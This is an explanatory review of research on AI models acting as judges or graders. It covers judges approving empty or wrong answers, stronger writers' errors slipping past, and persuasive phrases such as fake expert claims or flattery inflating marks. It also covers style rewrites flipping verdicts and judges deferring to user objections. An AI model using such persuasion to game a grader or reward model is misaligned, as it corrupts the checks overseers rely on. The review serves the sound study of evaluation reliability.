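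Other researchers have added persuasive phrases to complete maths answers, but the responses here contained no answer. The table gives each general-purpose judge's average false acceptance rate across all responses and datasets, and its highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. The last column gives accuracy on VerifyBench, which tests ordinary grading with a reference answer.

| Judge | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate | Accuracy in ordinary grading |
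|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Larger judges did not reliably approve fewer empty responses. Llama3-70B was much better than Llama3-8B at ordinary grading but approved slightly more of the empty responses, and Qwen2.5-72B approved about five times as many as Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, approved the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with human ones. The approval rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

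The large Qwen judges may have erred because they solved the problem themselves, saw that their solution matched the reference answer, and approved the response without looking at it properly. A judge too weak to solve the problem couldn't make that mistake. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that there was nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on AIME, a set of competition problems.

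The results for judges that reasoned first also fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning five times and take a majority vote. Its false acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on the easy GSM8K problems but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on AIME, where it would have solved far fewer problems. Reasoning lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, though its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. The explanation doesn't cover every result, because Llama3-8B approved 82% of the empty responses on AIME, where the problems are far too hard for it.

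Training can also reduce this weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as wrong, and added them to an existing set of training examples for judges. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained on the combined set approved 0.1% of the empty responses, with no loss of accuracy in ordinary grading. The test responses didn't appear in the added examples, so the judge hadn't just memorised them.

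The judges in this test date from 2024 and 2025. In *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of errors in automated grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still cite these rates as evidence that larger judges aren't reliably safer. It is an open question whether judges from late 2026 would approve an answer that is only a colon.

### Choosing between research proposals

A missing answer is an easy fault to define, but many tasks have no agreed answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal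 about 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. But the results suggest that this kind of judgement hasn't improved in step with general capability.

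More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at the highest setting. Among the models that Baig and colleagues tested at different effort levels, only Fable 5 improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time.

Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to the question each proposal answered. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the scoring guide told researchers not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models had the same guide but often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

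The same model wrote both proposals in every TASTE pair, and nobody made the worse one more eloquent or better argued. A researcher liked one proposal less, but neither is a wrong answer. The low scores are a reason to doubt that capable models can judge such work, but they don't show that good writing misled the models.

### More wrong approvals, or no improvement?

TASTE shows only that its judges failed to improve. They had to prefer one proposal in each pair, so it can't measure whether they accepted wrong answers more often.

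The larger GPT-OSS model also did no better than the smaller one when given doctored legal documents, and both got about 86% of the questions wrong. The doctored text lowered the larger model's accuracy by 49 percentage points from its score without documents, compared with 40 for the smaller model. This is similar to a larger persuasion effect with no rise in the false acceptance rate. The larger Qwen-3 model, by contrast, made slightly fewer errors than the smaller one.

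On the hard arithmetic problems, GPT-5.1 adopted more wrong answers than GPT-3.5. This result is the closest to the rationalisation argument, but it rests on eight cases, GPT-3.5 adopted more wrong answers on easier problems, and the models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

The empty responses are the only clear case of more capable judges approving more wrong answers. But the increase is large only within the Qwen2.5 family, and GPT-o1, the best of the general-purpose judges at ordinary grading, approved the fewest empty responses. An empty response also contains no argument, so the result is better evidence of judges not reading the response than of judges finding it convincing.

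## The view that the strength of the writer matters more than that of the judge

Changing the writer can matter as much as changing the judge. In Tu and colleagues' study, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains misled every judge. Another view is that how often a judge approves wrong answers usually depends mainly on who wrote them, and that a better judge only partly makes up for a stronger writer.

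### Why a better writer's mistakes are harder to catch

A weak writer makes careless errors. It gets a sum wrong, contradicts an earlier line or stops before giving an answer. A judge can catch many of these without being able to solve the problem, because it only has to compare one line with another. Better writers make fewer careless errors, so a larger share of their wrong answers come from a mistake near the start, such as an overlooked case, followed by correct work. Because the lines all agree with each other, the judge can find the mistake only by questioning the starting point, which is often about as hard as solving the problem.

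In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the task is to find the probability that the two numbers have an even sum. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 consist of two odd numbers and one consists of two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then added in the pairs with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o left out the pair of 2s and answered 25/36, but made no other mistake. The same judge approved this answer and, in its written check, repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd.

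So the judge could reach the right answer, at least with some help. Llama's solution had mentioned the pair of 2s, so the judge only had to add up the cases correctly. With GPT-4o's solution, the judge had to think of the missing case itself.

### Fifteen models as writers and judges

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea with 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model served as both writer and judge, and the judges had no answer key. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

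Strong writers fail mostly on hard problems, so a judge might approve more of their errors only because the problems are harder. To compare writers fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured false acceptance only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong answer per writer. They repeated this selection eight times and averaged the results.

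In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the judges approved a larger share of wrong answers from stronger writers, in all three subject areas. They also approved more of the stronger writers' right answers, but this rate was already above 70% for most judge-writer pairs and had less room to rise. Even if Qwen2.5-72B approved all of Qwen3-32B's right answers, that rate would be only 17 percentage points higher than its rate for wrong ones, so its approval would be weak evidence that an answer was right.

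The trend also held with the much larger Qwen3-235B and with two other sets of instructions for the judge, one of which required it to solve the problem first. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving their verdicts also approved more wrong answers from stronger writers, though the rise appears to have been smaller. Longer reasoning helped these judges catch more errors on easier problems.

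To check the explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, such as contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger writers had a smaller share of wrong answers with such errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't test whether judges treat strong and weak writers alike when their answers contain no surface errors. GPT-4.1-mini was also acting as a judge, so it could have overlooked more errors in well-organised solutions.

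Mistakes in the answer keys might also explain some of the trend. When a key is wrong, an answer marked wrong is more likely to be correct if it comes from a strong writer than from a weak one, and if it is correct, the judge is right to approve it. Zhou and colleagues used several methods to recognise right answers in unusual forms, but these wouldn't catch an error in the key.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the rise is due to persuasion, because the judges never saw the answers without the working. Testing computer programs can isolate the effect of the mistakes, because a test suite runs only the code and not any explanation that comes with it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 writers on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with the original tests as the judge and a more thorough set of tests as the answer key. The original tests passed 1.5%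 of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The ranking of the writers by skill almost exactly matched their ranking by false acceptance rate (correlation 0.97). Subtler mistakes can evidently raise this rate a great deal without any persuasion.

When answers are in words, explanations matter too. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well models' justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and those with more post-training were much more accurate, but their justifications were no more helpful to the reader and sometimes less so, particularly when the answer was wrong.

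### Where a better judge still helps

The judge's skill also mattered. Zhou and colleagues found that, across all the problems, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked quite different when they sorted the problems by difficulty, which they measured by the 15 models' average success rate.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's skill. On hard problems, which they solved 10–30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and barely rose in the other two areas. In one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily until a judge could solve about 90% of them, then rose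 steeply. Being able to solve a problem didn't guarantee a correct verdict. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points.

Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the writer's, which helps to explain the poor results on hard problems. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected a right answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time. When a question has few possible answers, this method can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the judge picks a wrong one, it will reject every right answer and approve any wrong answer that matches its own. If writers choose the two wrong options equally often, the judge's balanced accuracy is 25%.

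Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that keep only the answers they approve. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the writers got stronger. For strong writers, neither judge raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points. This is partly because strong writers leave fewer wrong answers to remove, but the two judges also became more alike in how many errors they caught. On the language reasoning problems, both approved more than half of the strongest writer's wrong answers, and GPT-4o approved more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it also approved more right answers.

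Filtering answers with a judge helped weaker writers more than stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both writers' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. A developer with a good judge may therefore lose little accuracy by using a cheaper writer whose mistakes are easier to catch.

These results may not carry over to current models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau on hard problems to judges that couldn't solve enough of them, and a judge from late 2026 would solve most of these problems easily. But it would also have to judge far stronger writers on harder problems. The experiment doesn't show which change would matter more.

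### Resetting the pass mark

A fixed standard can also become too lenient when the writer changes. When a judge scores answers, the developer chooses the threshold above which an answer passes. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) on maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 approved more of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B than of those by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the writer made no difference (p = 0.004). Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each writer, so that 90% of that writer's right answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 approved more of the stronger writer's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

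In an invented example, a judge scores ten right and ten wrong answers from each of two writers and passes any that score at least 60. The stronger writer presents its work better, which adds 15 points to each of its scores, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Answers | Scores | Passing at 60 | Passing at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker writer, right | 58, 62, 65, 68, 70, 73, 75, 78, 80, 84 | 9 | 4 |
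| Weaker writer, wrong | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 44, 48, 52, 63, 70 | 2 | 0 |
| Stronger writer, right | 73, 77, 80, 83, 85, 88, 90, 93, 95, 99 | 10 | 9 |
| Stronger writer, wrong | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 59, 63, 67, 78, 85 | 4 | 2 |

With the threshold at 60, the false acceptance rate is 20% for the weaker writer and 40% for the stronger one. Raising the threshold to 75 for the stronger writer brings the rate back to 20%, and nine of the ten right answers still pass. The judge could separate right answers from wrong ones equally well for both writers, so the higher rate came only from a misplaced threshold.

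A pass/fail test has no threshold to adjust. If a test suite passes 31 of 100 wrong programs, those 31 get the same result as the right programs that pass. Rejecting some of the passing programs at random would remove right and wrong ones in the same proportion. To catch the wrong ones, the developer needs new tests that they fail, which means building a better judge.

Resetting also fails if the stronger writer raises the scores of its wrong answers more than those of its right ones. If the wrong answers in the example had gained 30 points and the right ones 15, four wrong answers would still pass at 75. Iyengar's results suggest that reward models mostly don't have this problem, but those results come from two writers in one model family and one set of problems. Counting the reward models that approved more wrong answers also doesn't show how many more they approved.

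The same shift might explain the results of Zhou and colleagues. Their judges approved more right answers from stronger writers as well as more wrong ones, as greater leniency would predict. If a language model only accepts or rejects, a developer can't make it stricter by moving a threshold, but can collect several verdicts on each answer and require more approvals. This should help if right answers are approved more consistently than wrong ones.

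Either way, resetting the threshold requires knowing which of the new writer's answers are right. That is feasible when a developer replaces the writer only occasionally and can check a sample by hand. It is harder when the writer is training against the judge, because the writer changes continually.

### Mistakes that the writer and judge share

The writer's strength may not be the only reason that Qwen2.5-72B approved so many of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Both are Qwen models, while the weaker writer, Llama-3.1-8B, isn't. Models from one developer often have similar training data and methods, so they may misunderstand the same things. A judge with the writer's misconception will approve the resulting error however carefully it checks. Shared misconceptions could explain part of the jump from 32% to 83%, but the trend among judges from other developers shows that they can't explain all of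 it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Among the 21 models with full training, better problem solvers approved more wrong answers when they judged themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer when they judged models from other families. Judges also approved more wrong answers when the writer's solutions were more similar in content to their own, even when the two models came from different families.

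A judge's skill might protect it against other developers' models but not against models from its own family, which could explain some of the conflicting evidence about capable judges. But when a model judges its own answers, a more capable judge is also a more capable writer. Similarly, judges from a strong family are paired with strong writers when they judge answers from that family. Judges might therefore accept more wrong answers from their own family only because those answers are better written.

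The same problem affects the results on training for reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that this training made Qwen models approve their own wrong answers more often, while making them more useful as judges of other model families' answers. But the training also made the models better writers. It also changed what a separate check could add, because Qwen3 models already questioned or rechecked their work in 96% of their solutions, and any error that remained after this had already passed one check by the same model.

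*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of shared errors from that of the writer's strength. It tested six small models that read both images and text. When the models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, they approved 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then judged 20,394 wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient in general and some writers' errors being easier to accept.

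All six judges still favoured their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. Each ratio is the odds that a judge approves its own wrong answers divided by the odds that it approves other models' wrong answers, where odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose a wrong answer by another model has a 50% chance of approval. If the judge had written it, the chance would be about 70% at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

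Judges might prefer their own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models' preference for their own answers was 7 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong. But this average depends heavily on Gemma-4, which showed a difference of 26 points, and three of the six models showed almost no difference or one in the opposite direction. The study is therefore much better evidence that judges approve their own errors too readily than that they favour errors in particular.

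In another test, the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases they gave the same answer or one compatible with the original error, so these judges would mostly have made the mistake without an argument to mislead them. All six models are small, however, and the study doesn't show whether the problem grows or shrinks with capability.

Repeated checks by the same judge catch few of the errors that the judge tends to miss. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models answers that must pass several checks in a row. Suppose half of the answers are right, the judge approves all of these, and a single check approves 30% of the wrong ones. If every check made its mistakes independently, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3,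 the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones.

If some wrong answers fool the judge every time, the share of right answers among those that pass can never exceed

*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*)

where *q* is the share of all answers that are right and *b* is the share of wrong answers that always pass. With *q* at 50% and *b* at 10%, the limit is about 91%, however many checks the developer adds. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead.

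A panel of different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were each approved by at least six of eight AI judges. On these problems, taking the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut false acceptances by a quarter. Voting reinforces the more common verdict, so it reduces false acceptances only when most judges see the error.

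Models may share more blind spots as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by performance and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more capable bands. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same developer or architecture. This may be partly because accurate models rule out the implausible answers, so when they are wrong they tend to choose the same plausible one. A judge from another developer would still be likely to be misled by that answer. But in the tests by Lu and colleagues, better judges approved slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families, so any convergence hadn't yet cancelled out the benefit of a more capable judge.

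## Is the judge moved by style, or does it not know the answer?

A judge may approve a plausible wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because the writer's presentation sways it even though it knows enough to reject the answer. If the usual cause is ignorance, judges should become harder to fool as they learn more. If it is style, greater skill at the task may not help, and a judge with a better grasp of language might be swayed more by persuasive wording. Either cause fits the view that the writer matters most, since stronger writers make mistakes that take more knowledge to spot and also present them better.

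A developer can supply facts to a judge that lacks them, but a judge swayed by style needs different training, or answers with the persuasive style removed. To find out which problem a judge has, researchers can keep an answer's content the same and change its style, or keep its wording the same and change the information the judge has.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong maths solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, once as written and once with only a persuasive phrase added.

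The phrases used seven techniques: a claim that the judge had supported similar reasoning before ("consistency"), a request to reward the writer's effort ("reciprocity"), a claim that 93% of people agreed with the solution, a claim that an expert had checked it, flattery, an appeal to pity, and a suggestion that a model that values logic would naturally agree. An expert's genuine approval would be evidence, but the judge couldn't check the claim, and a writer could attach it to any solution.

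The paper's main results cover four of the judges. The largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when consistency phrases raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues also report an average increase for each technique, but those averages exclude the cases where marks fell. The table below includes those cases and weights the six benchmarks equally.

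| Judge | Average mark without a phrase | Average change, all seven techniques | Average change, consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | +2.4% | +4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.51 | +1.5% | +2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.38 | +1.1% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | −0.7% | +1.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't much safer. The phrases raised marks from Llama-3.1-70B more often than from the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini. Some results in the table are more favorable to capable judges. GPT-4o's marks rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and claims of majority support lowered its marks on all six benchmarks. But a writer trying to get a high mark would use whichever technique works best, and consistency phrases swayed Qwen2.5-72B more than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

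All these effects are small compared with the marks that wrong solutions got without any phrase. The largest increase in the main results was 0.31 points, while GPT-4o, the strictest of the four, gave the wrong solutions about 3 out of 5 without a phrase. Some of those marks were fair, because a solution with one arithmetic slip may deserve partial credit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports generous marking by 12 judges that rated responses one at a time without a reference answer. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation.

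If the phrases worked by filling gaps in the judge's knowledge, they should have had the least effect on easy problems. GPT-4o's results fit this. Consistency phrases raised its marks by 2.2% to 3.1% on the four harder benchmarks, but slightly lowered them on GSM8K and SVAMP, the two sets of grade-school problems. But Qwen2.5-72B's largest increase, 5.4%, was on SVAMP. A model of that size should be able to solve nearly all SVAMP problems, so gaps in its knowledge are a poor explanation for the increase.

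Hwang and colleagues ran further tests on only one judge, Qwen2.5-14B. Combining a consistency phrase with an appeal to the judge's identity as a logical model raised marks by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. In another test, the judge compared two solutions and could call a tie. Adding a consistency phrase to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%, while the other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Nearly all the extra wins replaced ties, so the phrase seems to have mattered most when the judge had no clear preference.

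Telling the judge in the prompt to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened appeals to consistency and pity, but appeals to identity and reciprocity still worked. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because it used the persuasive language in its own justification. However, the test is weak evidence that warnings fail in general. It used a single benchmark, on which no phrase had raised the judge's marks by more than 1.8% even without a warning, so there was little effect for a warning to reduce.

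### The same answers in a different format

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found much larger effects when they rewrote whole answers. In *Auditing the Judge*, they first looked for features of the answers that might explain cases where AI judges and people disagreed. They then took cases where judges and people agreed, changed one feature of an answer, and counted how often the judge changed its choice.

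EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that recasting answers as comprehensive lists reversed the judges' choices in 28.6% of cases on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of the list rewrites, and in 36.6% of separate cases where the researchers altered the length.

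Some of these changes affect content as well as style. A comprehensive list may cover more than the original, and a focus on implementation changes what an answer is about. The answers also came from human preference datasets, where often neither answer is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that presentation can decide a close comparison, but not how often a judge approves a false answer because of its presentation.

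The team also tried to correct the judges without retraining them. They estimated how much each feature shifted a judge's choices and removed that amount from its verdicts, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts. Training on biased examples may work better. In tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, it more than halved a small judge's flipped choices, although those tests measured different biases.

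### Giving the judge the right answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) kept the answers the same and varied the information given to the judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference solutions, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written solution.

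The team also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly as a writer. This let them compare the judge's verdicts on questions it could answer with its verdicts on questions it couldn't. They measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives kappa for judges that marked one answer at a time.

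| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Missing knowledge mattered a great deal for these five judges. Without a reference, all of them were close to guessing on the questions they couldn't answer. Giving them a human-written reference solution sharply raised their agreement with the human markers, even though the answers under review were as fluent as before. Qwen2.5-7B with a reference agreed with the markers more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

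A judge's own answer was a poor reference on questions the judge couldn't answer. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference to choose between a right and a wrong answer, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. With no reference, its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer was higher, at 0.30.

Whether a reference was correct also affected the judges' kappa more than who had written it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with the human-written solutions and 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human-written solutions that the team had edited to be wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

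Part of the improvement comes from the experiment's design, because the human markers worked from the same reference solutions that the team later gave the judges. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups of questions, so GPT-4o's score of 0.81 on questions it couldn't answer doesn't show that it judges better when it doesn't know the answer.

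A reference answer also makes judging easier, since the judge can compare two answers without understanding either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) separates this benefit from that of knowing the relevant facts. On 500 pairs of answers, a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Knowledge alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that the reference answer did. References can do harm when many answers are acceptable. In a test on summaries, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference, although the increase was within the noise under one of the two scoring methods.

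Reasoning can sometimes make up for missing knowledge, as when a judge derives a formula it has forgotten, but it can't supply a fact such as the name of a football club. Lu and colleagues found that judges improved results more on logic and maths than on problems that require recalling facts.

That makes it easy to mistake ignorance for persuasion when the questions are factual. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One model explained the right answer neutrally, another argued forcefully for a wrong one, and a judge from the same model family chose between them. The five model families had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna weighted each error by how confident the judge was:

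confidence-weighted error = total confidence in wrong choices ÷ total confidence in all choices

Most of the judges did best when answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers give the judge too little information and longer ones too much rhetoric. Most judges also made more confident errors on the ordinary questions than on those designed to trick models.

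The forceful answer was always the false one, so the experiment doesn't show what the forceful style added. One question asked which historic Spanish club, a founder of La Liga that plays in white and black, has a name beginning with "Real". The right answer is Real Union, and the persuasive model argued for Real Madrid. A judge with no information about Real Union might well choose Real Madrid without any argument. A comparison with a neutral explanation of the same wrong answer would have separated the effect of style from the judge's lack of knowledge.

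### Able to solve the problem but not to judge it

Krumdick and colleagues' judges did better with a reference answer even on questions they could answer themselves, so a model that can solve a problem may not use that ability when judging. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested models as both solvers and judges on the same multiple-choice, programming and multi-step problems. The models were often less accurate as judges. They were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions.

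A judge can miss an error like this even when it is able to solve the problem and the solution isn't written persuasively. Suppose the seventh line of a ten-line solution contains a wrong minus sign. A judge that reads the solution line by line may find each step familiar and overlook the sign, but if it solved the problem itself, it would see that the final answers differ. The judge in the prime-number example from Zhou, Xu and colleagues made a similar mistake.

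*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found that explicit marking criteria made judges more accurate. These criteria might help by directing the judge's attention, even if they contain no facts that the judge lacked. Errors of inattention might also become rarer as models become more capable, but only if better models check more carefully. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that being better at solving problems wasn't enough on easy maths problems.

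### The same argument in a different setting

A judge's verdict can also depend on who seems to be speaking. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, everyday reasoning and academic subjects. After a model answered, they showed it another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as a user's reply or side by side with its original answer, and asked it to choose between the two answers. Its original answer was right in about half the cases.

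The models chose the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's reply. Their knowledge and the argument were the same in both settings, so the most likely explanation is that they deferred to the user. Suttle and Lillis saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reversed far more of its legal verdicts after a user objected.

Kim and Khashabi also varied the reply. The models were more likely to accept a reply with detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. Yet casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" persuaded them more than formal critiques did, despite offering little or no justification.

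Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, directly compared appeals to authority with reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose between two chatbot responses to each of 100 prompts, then faced a challenge to their verdict. Some challenges expressed doubt, some said that experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring the other response. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts, but almost none when the researchers only asked them to reconsider. The appeal to experts worked better than the reasons did. When the judges changed their verdicts, their new justifications had little in common with the old ones, and they reported high confidence even in verdicts that were easy to overturn.

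Dutta and Moharir classed 64% of the reversals as harmful. A judge that was right about two thirds of the time would produce a similar figure by reversing its verdicts at random, so this figure isn't evidence that the challenges were more likely to overturn good verdicts than bad ones.

A second test suggests that the judges weren't simply following the challenger. This time the researchers chose which response the challenger would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so some challenges supported the verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the favoured response 1.8 percentage points less often than after a neutral request to reconsider. If the neutral request changed almost nothing, about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured response and 11% moved away from it, so some judges must have abandoned a verdict that the challenger agreed with. They may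 have taken any challenge as a sign of a mistake, without paying much attention to what it said.

Direct evidence doesn't always stop a judge from deferring, either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to inspect the results of an AI agent's work. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Two judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. This is only one example, and the judge rejected good work instead of approving bad work. But it had checked the decisive fact, so the error can't have come from not knowing it.

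### Knowing the answer and being stubborn

A judge that resists all these appeals may still judge badly because it favors what it already believes. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive 27,756 arguments were. The arguments took different sides on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. The models gave higher ratings to claims that matched beliefs they had acquired in training. They rated a bare assertion of such a belief above a well-made argument against it, even when they were told to judge only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings for claims the models agreed with made up 88% of the failures. The same problem appeared when models graded essays and judged debates.

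A judge like this may reject an argument for a false claim because the conclusion contradicts its beliefs, without having found a flaw in the argument. That works well as long as its beliefs are true, but the judge will be equally hard to persuade when they are false.

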